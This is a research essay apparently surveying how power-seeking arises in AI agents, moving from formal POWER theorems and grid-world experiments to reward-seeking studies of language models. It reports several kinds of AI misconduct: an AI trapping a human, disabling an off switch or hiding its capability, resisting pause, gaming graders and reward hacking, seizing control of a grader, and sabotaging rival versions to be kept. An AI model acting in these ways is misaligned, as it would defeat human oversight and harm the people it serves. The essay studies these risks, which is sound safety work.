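Gavrilets's groups fight because they want the same resources. Agents with unrelated goals may also compete for resources. A machine designed to prove theorems and a person building a house may need the same electricity, even though their goals don't conflict. The argument that power helps with almost any goal implies that each agent has a reason to gain power, but not that one agent's gain must be another's loss.

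Tarsney thinks power must be partly rivalrous between agents that want different things, but he leaves this question open. He says it would be valuable to work out formally when disempowering others becomes useful for most goals.

### POWER when others are acting too

Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, which takes the best result an agent could get for each of many possible goals and averages them. When several agents act, that best result depends on what the others do. Stavrianos illustrates this with a team producing a piece of work. If your colleagues carry out every order, you can get whatever result you want, but if they sabotage everything you try, you can get very little. Usually they have aims of their own, and your POWER lies somewhere in between.

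To define it, suppose each player *i* draws a goal *t* at random and then chooses an action. Let σ describe how everyone plays, meaning the action (or random mixture of actions) that each player chooses for each goal it might have. Let *f*ᵢ(*t*, *a*) be the payoff player *i* expects from action *a* when its goal is *t* and the others play as σ describes. Then

POWERᵢ(σ) = E[max over *a* of *f*ᵢ(*t*, *a*)],

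where E is the average over the goals player *i* might have. This is the best the player can expect, given how the others play.

Another approach is to assume the worst about the others. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a person who receives messages from an AI adviser, and defines the person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser sends. If a kind ruler could ruin you but never will, you may have plenty of POWER by Stavrianos's definition but little by this stricter one.

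### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game whose payoffs total *c*, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*. The sum equals *c* exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, which here means that no player could do better by changing only its own play, for any goal it might have.

The proof is short:

1. Let *U*ᵢ be the payoff that player *i* actually expects under σ, averaged over its possible goals.
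2. For any goal, the best action pays at least as much as whatever the player actually does. So POWERᵢ is at least *U*ᵢ.
3. Adding this up over the players, their total POWER is at least the total of the payoffs they actually expect.
4. In a constant-sum game that total is *c*, however they play. So their total POWER is at least *c*.
5. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making its best choice for every goal, which is what a Nash equilibrium means.

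In other words, total POWER is *c* plus all the gains that players are failing to take.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 and the second loses 1. If they differ, the second wins 1 and the first loses 1, so *c* is 0. Each player has only one goal, so its POWER is the best payoff available to it. Suppose both always show heads. The first player is already getting 1, and the second could get 1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so the sum is 2. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than 0 whatever it does, so the sum is 0.

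| How both players play | POWER of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 2 |
| Heads three times in four | 1/2 | 1 |
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 |

Two chess beginners are in a similar position to the players who always show heads. Either could win easily by suddenly playing well, because the other makes so many mistakes. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take their opportunities. This would fit Turner's earlier conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they are fairly advanced.

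Your POWER depends on how the others play, so getting better at chess lowers your opponent's POWER but doesn't raise your own. Two poor players also have more total POWER than two good ones, although each pair's payoffs add up to the same amount. The fall in total POWER is therefore a loss of opportunities that nobody was using, and doesn't mean that welfare fell.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes opposed goals. It shows that agents who are already rivals for payoffs become rivals for POWER once they play well, but it doesn't cover agents whose goals are unrelated.

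### Between shared and opposed goals

Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players win 1 if the coins match and both lose 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, their POWER again adds up to 2, but now neither has a reason to change. Stavrianos suspected that when players have identical rewards, their POWER adds up to the sum of the most each could have. That is true here if the players coordinate, but if both choose at random with equal chances, the sum is 0 and neither can do better by changing alone. Players with identical rewards can therefore have low POWER because of poor coordination, without any rivalry.

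Unrelated goals fall between these cases, and an invented example shows where. Two people share a room with one radio that gets three stations. Each person's enjoyment of each station is a random number between 0 and 1. Whoever holds the remote picks their favourite station, so their enjoyment is the highest of three random draws, which averages 3/4. The other person's average enjoyment depends on how the two people's tastes are related.

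| Tastes | POWER with the remote | POWER without it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Unrelated | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Exactly opposed | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Suppose two people share one radio, and whoever has the remote chooses what plays. If their tastes are identical, it doesn't matter who has it. If their tastes are unrelated, losing the remote lowers a person's payoff from 3/4 to 1/2, which is half the drop when tastes are opposed. So unrelated goals are enough to make control worth competing for when there is only one radio. If each person has a radio and headphones, both get 3/4 and the rivalry disappears.

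Losing power to an agent with unrelated goals is no worse than having choices made at random, since the agent is no more likely to choose what people hate than what they love. But people have spent thousands of years arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so the relevant comparison for humanity is with the control it already has rather than with a random world.

### A human and an AI on a grid

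Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used simulations to find out whether unrelated goals would set a person and a powerful AI against each other. Their first two-agent experiments took place on a grid of 3 by 3 cells. An agent standing for the human and another standing for the AI could each be in any of the nine cells, including the same one, which gives 81 joint states. Each agent had a random reward between 0 and 1 for every joint state. The experiment went as follows:

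1. The researchers drew a goal for each agent.
2. The human learned its best policy while the AI moved at random. This represents people adapting to a world without powerful AI.
3. The researchers froze the human's policy, and the AI learned its best policy against it. They assumed that an AI would learn so much faster than a person that the person would seem to be standing still.
4. They calculated how well each agent could expect to do from every joint state, and averaged the results over many pairs of goals.

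They chose this procedure partly because a game can have several equilibria, which would leave POWER without a definite value. The human's figure therefore measures how well its old policy works after the AI has arrived, whereas Stavrianos's definition uses the best the human could do against the AI.

When both agents had the same goal, they had the same POWER in every state. The human did slightly better with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI made better use of the freedom to move.

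When the human and the AI had unrelated goals, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, meaning that states that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, but the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. So the human would have benefited from confining the AI, while the AI had little to gain from confining the human.

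The researchers then varied how closely the goals were related by giving the AI exactly the human's goal in some draws and an unrelated one in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

At 0.2, one AI in five had exactly the human's goal and the other four had goals unrelated to it. The zero is an average over these very different cases, so we can't infer from it that an AI has to share about a fifth of our values, or how much alignment any particular AI needs. The figure also depends strongly on how the researchers mixed the two kinds of goal. And correlation is a poor measure of alignment, since two agents can agree about most states while one's favourite is among the other's worst.

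### When the agents can block each other

In the follow-up, Harris and simonsdsuo moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells, or 961 joint states, and kept their goals unrelated. They compared short-sighted agents, which valued a reward one step later at 10% of an immediate reward, with far-sighted agents, which valued it at 99%. They then barred the agents from sharing a cell, so that one could block the other.

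| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule made short-sighted agents less opposed. Both lost options when they stood next to each other, so both benefited from keeping apart. Far-sighted agents became more opposed because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the states where it was about to be able to do this, and the human's was much lower there than elsewhere. The advantage appeared fairly abruptly once the agents were far-sighted enough to value a reward one step later at more than about 90% of a reward now.

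No agent in the maze had the goal of gaining POWER or outranking the other. The researchers calculated POWER afterwards from policies the agents had learned for arbitrary goals. If trapping the human helps with many of those goals, then power is useful as a means, which doesn't support the idea that AI systems will want power for its own sake.

### How much depends on the assumptions

An agent with an unrelated goal still cares where the human is because the experiment's rewards depend on the joint state, which includes both agents' positions. An AI that traps the human probably benefits because it can then settle on a joint state it likes without the human moving and changing it. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other on the 3 by 3 grid, where agents pass through each other, and the correlation between their POWER would be zero. The experiment doesn't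 measure how often real agents care about something that other agents can also change.

Assuming random goals may also be misleading because developers don't draw an AI's goals at random, so Thorstad's objection to shuffling goals applies here too. Tarsney adds that an agent might be averse to seeking power and refuse to seek it even when power would help. He points out that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is just as likely, so the possible aversion doesn't change the general prediction. But developers who deliberately train systems not to overpower people do know something about them, and they are trying to make the aversion more likely.

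Freezing the human's policy exaggerates the conflict. A person who could relearn would avoid a corridor after being trapped in it once, and would do at least as well against the AI as one who kept the old policy, so some of the human's loss comes from outdated habits. But a human who adapts might also block the AI in return, which would give the AI a reason to take the human's position into account that it lacked in the first experiment.

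The AI on the grid also plays perfectly against a human whose policy it knows. Real systems are less capable, and the constant-sum theorem suggests that rivalry for POWER is weaker among agents that miss opportunities. It is doubtful that better training would make real systems more like the agents in the model. Turner later pointed out that reward need not become a system's goal. This applies here too, and Turner has added it as a warning at the top of Stavrianos's post.

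### Whether trade would remove the rivalry

The two agents on the grid have nothing to offer each other, but real AI systems still depend on people for chips, electricity and labour. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks how long that dependence would protect us.

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a large enough share *x* to keep their labour and institutions going, the AI is fully productive with the remaining 1 − *x*. If they don't, the AI can take everything but produces only a fraction θ as much from each unit. An AI that doesn't care about people at all will therefore prefer the deal only if

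1 − *x* > θ.

Suppose that AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, so that people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. If a fifth is also enough to sustain human labour, a deal that benefits both sides is possible only while θ is below 0.8. This condition depends on how much the AI still needs people, not on how capable it is, because capability multiplies what the AI gets with and without the deal by the same factor.

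Even when such a deal exists, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If a powerful AI could outbid people for land and energy, what people would have without a deal might be less than they had before AI existed. Two parties with unrelated goals could then peacefully agree to terms that left one of them worse off than if they had never met.

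Once the AI no longer needs people (θ = 1), trade can't protect them. They can still do well if they are able to impose large enough losses on the AI, or if it cares about them. Let α be the weight that the AI gives to human welfare and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own goal. Let κ be what it can produce for that goal from all the resources, *h* the share people need, and *b* their welfare before AI. Leaving them that share means giving up κ*h* of its own output, so the AI must care enough that α*b* is at least (1 − α)κ*h*. This gives

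α ≥ κ*h* / (κ*h* + *b*).

In Mohseni's units, *b* is about 0.63. With *h* at 0.2, the AI needs a weight of at least 0.24 if κ is 1, 0.76 if κ is 10, and 0.97 if κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the more an AI could do with our resources, the more it must care about us to leave them alone.

This pattern depends on the AI's use for resources continuing to grow faster than people can learn to live well on less, which Mohseni states as an assumption but doesn't prove. If people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's, the requirement levels off. Mohseni also accepts that an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from people will leave them no worse off. Barnett, whom Mohseni cites as an opposing view, argues that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them.

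Horses are a less comforting precedent because they lost out to people whose goals weren't opposed to theirs. After tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared. Feeding them took land and money that people could use for something else. The comparison isn't exact, since people controlled how many horses were born.

Changes in power can also turn trading partners into rivals. An AI that expects to become much stronger can't easily promise to keep today's terms, because nobody may be able to hold it to them later. People who foresee this might halt its development even though both sides would gain from continuing under a binding promise. In Mohseni's model, a highly capable AI may then have a reason to hide its capability. Even an AI aligned with people may have this reason if it values continuing and hiding is easy enough.

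### When helping one person weakens another

An AI with no aims beyond helping its user can still reduce someone else's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 by 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach goals that kept reappearing in new places. The assistant learned to help the user and received no reward for anything that happened to the bystander.

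The researchers measured each person's influence by how strongly their actions affected the grid's state three steps later. A person has no influence if every move leads to the same state. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's influence, while others worked out what the user was trying to reach and helped them reach it. The researchers counted the layouts in which the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

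| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence when the assistant maximised the user's influence | Bystander lost influence when the assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In four of the eight combinations, the bystander lost influence in fewer than half of the layouts, so harm to bystanders was common but far from inevitable. The harm also didn't grow steadily with the assistant's abilities. An assistant that could move any box often did less harm than one that had to stand among the boxes and got in the way.

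The largest difference appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated these movements as interference. An assistant that maximised the user's influence already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it. With the same unrelated goals and the same grid, harm was either frequent or nearly universal, depending on what the developers had told the assistant to maximise.

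Among 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, rewarding the assistant for both people's influence raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, though the user earned less reward. The people in this study never adapted to what the AI was doing, as was also true on Harris and simonsdsuo's grid.

### Training agents to limit power

Developers can also include power in the training objective. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) define one agent's power over another as the amount by which the other's expected reward would fall if the first took the action most harmful to the other for a single step. They train each agent to maximise its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ sets how much weight the agent gives to its own vulnerability.

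In their simplest example, an agent can choose a risky action worth 3, which a hostile partner could reduce to 0, or a safe action worth 2 whatever the partner does. The risky action gives the partner a power of 3, so a penalty of λ times that power lowers the action's value to 3 − 3λ. The agent should choose the safe action when λ is greater than 1/3.

Li and Dennis then trained two simulated cooks, one with onions and one with tomatoes, who shared a reward for making soup. They could use a nearby shared pot or more distant private pots. They could make soup fastest if one cook used the shared pot, but the other could then spoil the soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With the power penalty, the cooks earned about 10% less reward, and each cook's power over the other fell by about 60%.

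They also tried a version in which mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Cooks trained only for reward were often vulnerable to this. A penalty at every step nearly eliminated the danger, with a similar loss of reward. Another method, which occasionally replaced a partner's action with a harmful one during training, did not, because λ was so small that the harmful actions were too rare to learn from.

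These agents all wanted the same thing, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with unrelated goals. Using the method between people and AI could also be risky. A person with an off switch has a great deal of power over an AI, in the sense that pressing the switch would sharply reduce the AI's reward. An AI that learned to minimise others' power over it would have a reason to disable the switch. For safety, developers would need to limit the AI's power over people instead.

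*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives an AI the objective of increasing people's power, without pushing that objective to its extreme. In small test cases, the AI had incentives to ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes. But it might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused if that increased people's total power, and it might transfer power from some people to others. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the approach for several people whose goals may change, without having the AI guess those goals. The AI has to combine everyone's power into a single measure, so when two people want control of the same thing, the choice of measure helps determine who gets it.

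## Does training under competition change what a system aims at?

Developers who make power an explicit part of a system's objective know what they have asked for, but a system rewarded only for winning contests may develop a goal that nobody specified. It may aim to outrank rivals, aim for what winning brings, or act from mere habit. These can all look alike during training, so researchers have to change the conditions to tell them apart.

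### Three tests

One way to test whether competition has changed what a system aims at is to keep the other agents in place but stop rewarding wins. In hide-and-seek, the hiders lost reward when they were seen, and they locked the ramps away. If they still did this once the penalty was removed, staying hidden for the reward could no longer explain it.

Another test is whether an agent will give up something it values for a higher rank that brings no other benefit, as in the public ranking that would test Zador and LeCun's view. Only an agent that wants rank for its own sake should do so.

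The remaining test is to move the system to a new setting where its old tactics don't work. A system that aims to get ahead will look for other ways to do so, while one that has learned only a tactic will repeat it or act without a clear aim.

A system can pass one of these tests for the wrong reason, so the three work best together. A habit of competing could outlast its usefulness, as the maze agent's habit of collecting keys did. An agent that treats rank as a means could pass the test of new settings by seeking rank wherever it was useful.

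| What the system has learned | Competes when winning brings nothing | Gives up reward for rank alone | Finds new ways to get ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tactic | Often, until more training removes it | Only by accident | No |
| To seek rank as a means | No, once it notices | No | Yes, where rank is useful |
| To want rank for its own sake | Yes | Yes, if the price is low enough | Yes |

An agent's behaviour in new settings is also hard to interpret because it depends on what stood out during training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. An agent might therefore pursue rivals in a new setting because rivals were the most conspicuous thing in its training,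 even if it was never rewarded for beating them.

### Hierarchies among agents that play Chicken

The clearest case of rank emerging without any reward for it comes from Rachum and colleagues, who trained 300 groups of six agents on the game of Chicken. Each agent had its own neural network and trained only within its own group. In each round, the researchers paired the agents at random, and each agent saw only a number that identified its opponent.

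The groups settled into 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared in more than three groups. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 rankings drawn at random would include about 245 different ones. So chance alone seems to have decided which agent ranked highest, as we would expect among agents that start out alike.

The shape of the hierarchies is harder to attribute to luck. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a separate coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each of the 15 pairs in a group of six, about 98% of the hierarchies would have contained a cycle. A likely explanation is that each agent uses one network against all five opponents, so learning to play hawk against one makes it more likely to play hawk against the others.

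In another experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the number identifying an agent's opponent with a random one. They raised the share of random numbers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with ten groups at each step. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the smaller the difference in aggression within pairs and the weaker the hierarchy. Dominance in these groups therefore depended on agents recognizing their opponents. An agent that aimed to dominate in general could still have played hawk against everyone, though heavy losses from fights would soon have discouraged this.

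### What a settled rank is worth

The payoffs explain why the agents in these groups form ranks and why the lower-ranked ones accept their position. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. An agent facing a reliable hawk loses 2 by yielding and 10 by fighting, so it yields even if it has no preference for submission.

Now suppose two agents have no settled rank and each plays hawk with probability *q*. Playing hawk then brings an average of

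5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*,

and playing dove brings −2*q*. At the equilibrium the two must be equal, or each agent would drop the worse option. This gives *q* = 5/13, or about 0.38. Each agent expects −10/13, or about −0.77, largely because the two fight in about 15% of their meetings.

If one agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, they never fight. The hawk gets 5 and the dove, the subordinate, gets −2, an average of 1.5. The pair is much better off than before, but the subordinate is worse off, with −2 instead of −0.77.

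In a full group, most agents dominate some members and yield to others. The payoffs below are for a hierarchy without cycles in which every pair meets equally often.

| Place in the hierarchy | Companions it dominates | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 5.0 |
| Second | 4 | 3.6 |
| Third | 3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 1 | −0.6 |
| Bottom | 0 | −2.0 |

Five of the six agents do better than the −0.77 they would get without ranks, though the fifth only barely does, and the bottom agent does worse. Rank in this game is mostly a way to prevent fights, and the agents near the bottom bear most of the burden. Two agents that took turns playing hawk would also avoid fights, and would get 1.5 each. But these agents see only the opponent's number, so they can't tell whose turn it is. Inequality emerged partly because the game didn't allow a fairer arrangement.

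### How newcomers learn their place

Hierarchies can also outlast most of their members. Rachum and colleagues placed trained agents from one group among untrained agents, which took over the missing members' numbers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with about 50% by chance.

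The experienced agents maintain the old ranking by playing as before. They play hawk against the numbers they used to dominate, so a newcomer that holds one of those numbers and plays hawk gets −10. They yield to a newcomer that holds a high-ranking number. When two newcomers meet, they must be applying something they learned from playing the experienced agents. This fits the explanation that cycles are rare because agents that succeed with hawk against some opponents tend to play it against the rest too.

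That spillover is the closest these agents get to passing the test of new settings. They still don't come very close, because the newcomers play the same game for the same payoffs and the habit carries over only from one opponent's number to another.

The experiment has no stage where playing hawk stops being beneficial, and adding one would tell us little because the agents can't observe whether the contest is still on. Their networks would repeat the same moves until further training changed them. High rank also has no downside for the agents, and each step up the table always earns 1.4 more per game. The researchers suggest adding a downside to dominance in future work, since high rank brings risks and sacrifices in animal and human societies.

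An agent's policy in this game is just a probability of playing hawk against each of five opponents, which is hardly enough to represent a goal. The hierarchies resemble those of animals in some respects. In groups of twelve agents, as in groups of twelve male mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But the researchers chose the training speed that gave the closest match, and the agents could show a similar pattern of wins without having motives similar to those of mice.

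### Sellers, candidates and news posts

Language models can have a much wider range of goals. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three simulated markets: sales, elections and social media. In the election, the model turned a real candidate's biography into a campaign statement, and on social media it turned a news article into a post. Simulated voters or users then chose between two versions, as the customers had in the sales market.

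Rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, trained the model only on the winning version and the reasoning behind it. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what the audience thought. Afterwards, another language model checked the new texts for deception and other harms, and human reviewers checked that second model's accuracy.

The results for text feedback are below. The share of wins is the percentage of contests that the trained model won against the original, so 50% would mean no improvement.

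| Market and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading content before | False or misleading content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election texts also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour remained rare but became more common for both models. These increases occurred even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

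The study's headline figures are more dramatic, but some of them pair results from different models or training methods. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. They also pair a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, both come from Qwen trained with the same method. The rise in disinformation is large partly because Qwen's posts rarely contained any before.

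El and Zou find a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, which is a worrying tendency, but the two did not always rise together. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of their contests with the original, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

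### Changed behaviour or changed goals

The contest in this experiment is unusual because the model writes both versions itself, each without seeing the other. The process is much like an editor asking for two drafts and keeping the better one. The model can improve under this training without any idea of a rival or any wish to outrank one.

The results are equally consistent with a model that has learned what customers like and a model that aims to win. To distinguish the two, the simulated customers could rate one pitch at a time. If training on those ratings increased misrepresentation by as much, the cause would be learning to please an audience. A larger increase when pitches compete would point to the competition itself.

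The three tests don't support the stronger reading. The researchers tried the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, so the models hadn't just memorised winning sentences. But the new items came from the same markets, so the change of setting was modest. One could remove the competition by asking the trained seller for a plain catalogue entry that no customer will compare with anything. If it still invented a silicone case, that would suggest a writing habit rather than an aim to win. The seller also never had a chance to give up sales in exchange for a higher rank.

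El and Zou show that the models' behaviour changed, which matters in itself, but they don't show that competition gave either model a competitive goal.

### Systems that aim at the score

Højmark and colleagues come much closer to detecting an aim. Their experiments on stages of o3's training, in which a late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, also included tests with no moral content. They used choices that make no difference to whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned from invented documents that the grader prefers double quotation marks and that OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

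gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when the leaders prefer them).

If the first copy used double marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents had to set the grader's preference against someone else's. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preference, and the models tended to assume that the others shared it. One model that aimed to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain style, and adopted the style because it concluded that the leaders would want to follow the law. Someone looking only at its behaviour might have thought the model cared about European law.

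Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When it chose between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the average gap changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anyone with a preference. The method also identified the right party on short programming tasks when tested on models the researchers had deliberately trained to please a known party.

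In the late version, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task left the rate of promise-breaking close to where it had been before the documents, while believing that the grader rewards honesty changed it. In the early version, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The documents therefore revealed an existing change in the model rather than corrupting an honest one. By late in training, its honesty had come to depend much more on whether it thought honesty would score well.

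*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how the grader assigns reward. A reward-hacking model might learn the tactic of always skipping difficult checks on its code, without considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker works out what earns reward in the case at hand, so it may behave well if good behaviour scores highest. The two seem to go together. The researchers applied their measure to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

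### How reward-seeking fares on the tests

The three tests can be applied to reward-seeking by replacing rank with score. The choice of quotation marks is a good test of behavior in a new setting, because neither style is better and the model had only just learned of the grader's supposed preference. It could not choose from habit and had to apply something like "do what the grader likes" to an unfamiliar case. However, nearly all the evidence comes from coding, and Højmark and colleagues say that a model may seek reward there but follow other rules in ordinary conversation.

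There is also some evidence that the model would give something up for the score. In one test, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray data in the request indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. But it gave up what the user wanted, which may not have been worth anything to the model.

Nobody has shown what such a model does once the grading stops. A system that wants approval for its own sake might look for another grader to please. A system that pleases graders only to avoid changes to its goals would be more dangerous, because it would have no reason to keep pleasing them once they lost their power over it.

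The effect may also be less general than the o3 results suggest. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after the same kind of training, but the effect did not appear. One failure on a different model doesn't overturn the original finding, but it suggests that training by reward alone is not enough to produce reward-seeking. The amount and variety of training, or the model's ability, may also matter.

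### A high score is not a high rank

Seeking a high score and seeking status are easy to confuse, because winners usually have both. Suppose a system can either score 8 while its rival scores 5, or score 10 while its rival scores 12. A system that cares only about its own score would choose to score 10, while one that wants to be ahead would choose to score 8.

In a two-player constant-sum game, a system never has to choose between raising its own score and beating its rival, because any gain in its score is also a gain on the rival. Training on such games alone can't show which of the two the system aims at, and gives it no reason to favor either. Hide-and-seek has this problem, since the hiders' reward was always the opposite of the seekers'. Chicken separates the two aims a little better, because when both players choose hawk, they tie but both score very badly.

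The two aims also point to different dangers. A status-seeker needs other agents because it wants their good opinion or submission, while a reward-seeker needs only the grader. It might do best by taking control of the grader, which Højmark and colleagues mention as an extreme case. It would then be seeking power, but as a means to a score rather than to stand above anyone.

Some aims lie between seeking a high score on a task and seeking status. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several similar motives, and that their risks differ. For example, a system might aim to be the version its developers keep. Because the developers choose between versions, this system would have rivals even if it had trained alone, and it would have a reason to make them look worse. It would seek rank as a means to survival, which is much closer to seeking status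 than seeking a high score is.

### Why varied training may favour the score

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training by reward. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

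*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier and simpler model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diverse the tasks must be, roughly according to a power law.

A simplified calculation conveys the idea. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, split evenly among *k* kinds of task. Each kind has its own local trick that earns full reward, and there is also a general strategy, "work out what the grader wants", that earns full reward everywhere. Each successful round multiplies the weight of a strategy by 1.1. A local trick benefits only from the 100/*k* rounds on its own kind of task, while the general strategy benefits from all 100. So the general strategy gains on each trick by a factor of

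1.1^(100 − 100/*k*).

If the general strategy starts out 1,000 times less common than each trick, the results are as follows.

| Kinds of task | Rounds that strengthen each trick | General strategy's weight relative to each trick at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 |

The trick stays ahead when there is only one kind of task, but with ten, the general strategy overtakes every trick, even though the total amount of training is the same and the general strategy never scores better on any single task. This result depends on lessons from one kind of task carrying over fully to the others. If a model learns to consider the grader while coding but not while giving medical advice, the general strategy's advantage shrinks.

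The same reasoning applies to rank. "Get ahead of the others" is also a general strategy, but it works only in tasks with rivals. Suppose that 40 of the 100 rounds have a visible rival. Seeking rank is then rewarded in those 40 rounds and seeking the score in all 100, so the ratio of score-seeking to rank-seeking grows by a factor of 1.1^60, or about 300. A developer who mixes contests with solitary tasks such as proofs and programs should therefore expect reward-seeking before status-seeking. This advantage disappears if every task is a contest, because both strategies then work everywhere, so training agents entirely on bargaining, bidding and games would be riskier.

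How common a motive is at the start matters as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread during training by reward. Its researchers could predict the changes more accurately when they combined two things, the behaviour's frequency at the end of the previous stage, in which the model imitates examples, and its advantage under the reward. For the reward *R* itself, their equation is

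d*R*/d*t* = κησ,

where κη is a constant for the training method and σ is how widely the scores of different attempts at the same task vary. When every attempt scores the same, σ is zero and training has nothing to choose between. The researchers fitted the constant on one training run, and the predicted gains then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

On this account, even a strong incentive has little effect on a behaviour that the model never tries. The agents playing Chicken tried hawk and dove from the beginning because those were their only moves. Acting on a wish to be admired or feared is much more complicated, so a model is less likely to start doing it by chance. If a model already has some tendency to act on such a wish when training by reward begins, competition could strengthen that tendency.

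## Do language models take on human motives for status and power?

Language models learn from text written by people who compete for rank, so they may have some tendency to seek admiration or control before anyone trains them by reward. Memoirs, novels and forum arguments are full of such competition, but also of people who keep promises, share credit and disapprove of anyone who grabs power. A model that imitates people could pick up either kind of motive, or both.

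Experiments have not yet shown that any language model wants status for its own sake, in the sense that it would give something up for a higher rank that brought no other benefit. They clearly show that models respond to status, which can mean giving way to someone they take to be senior. There is also some evidence that models use rank and control as a means to other ends, which can mean threatening a model they supervise to get a task done.

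### How a motive could get from text into a model

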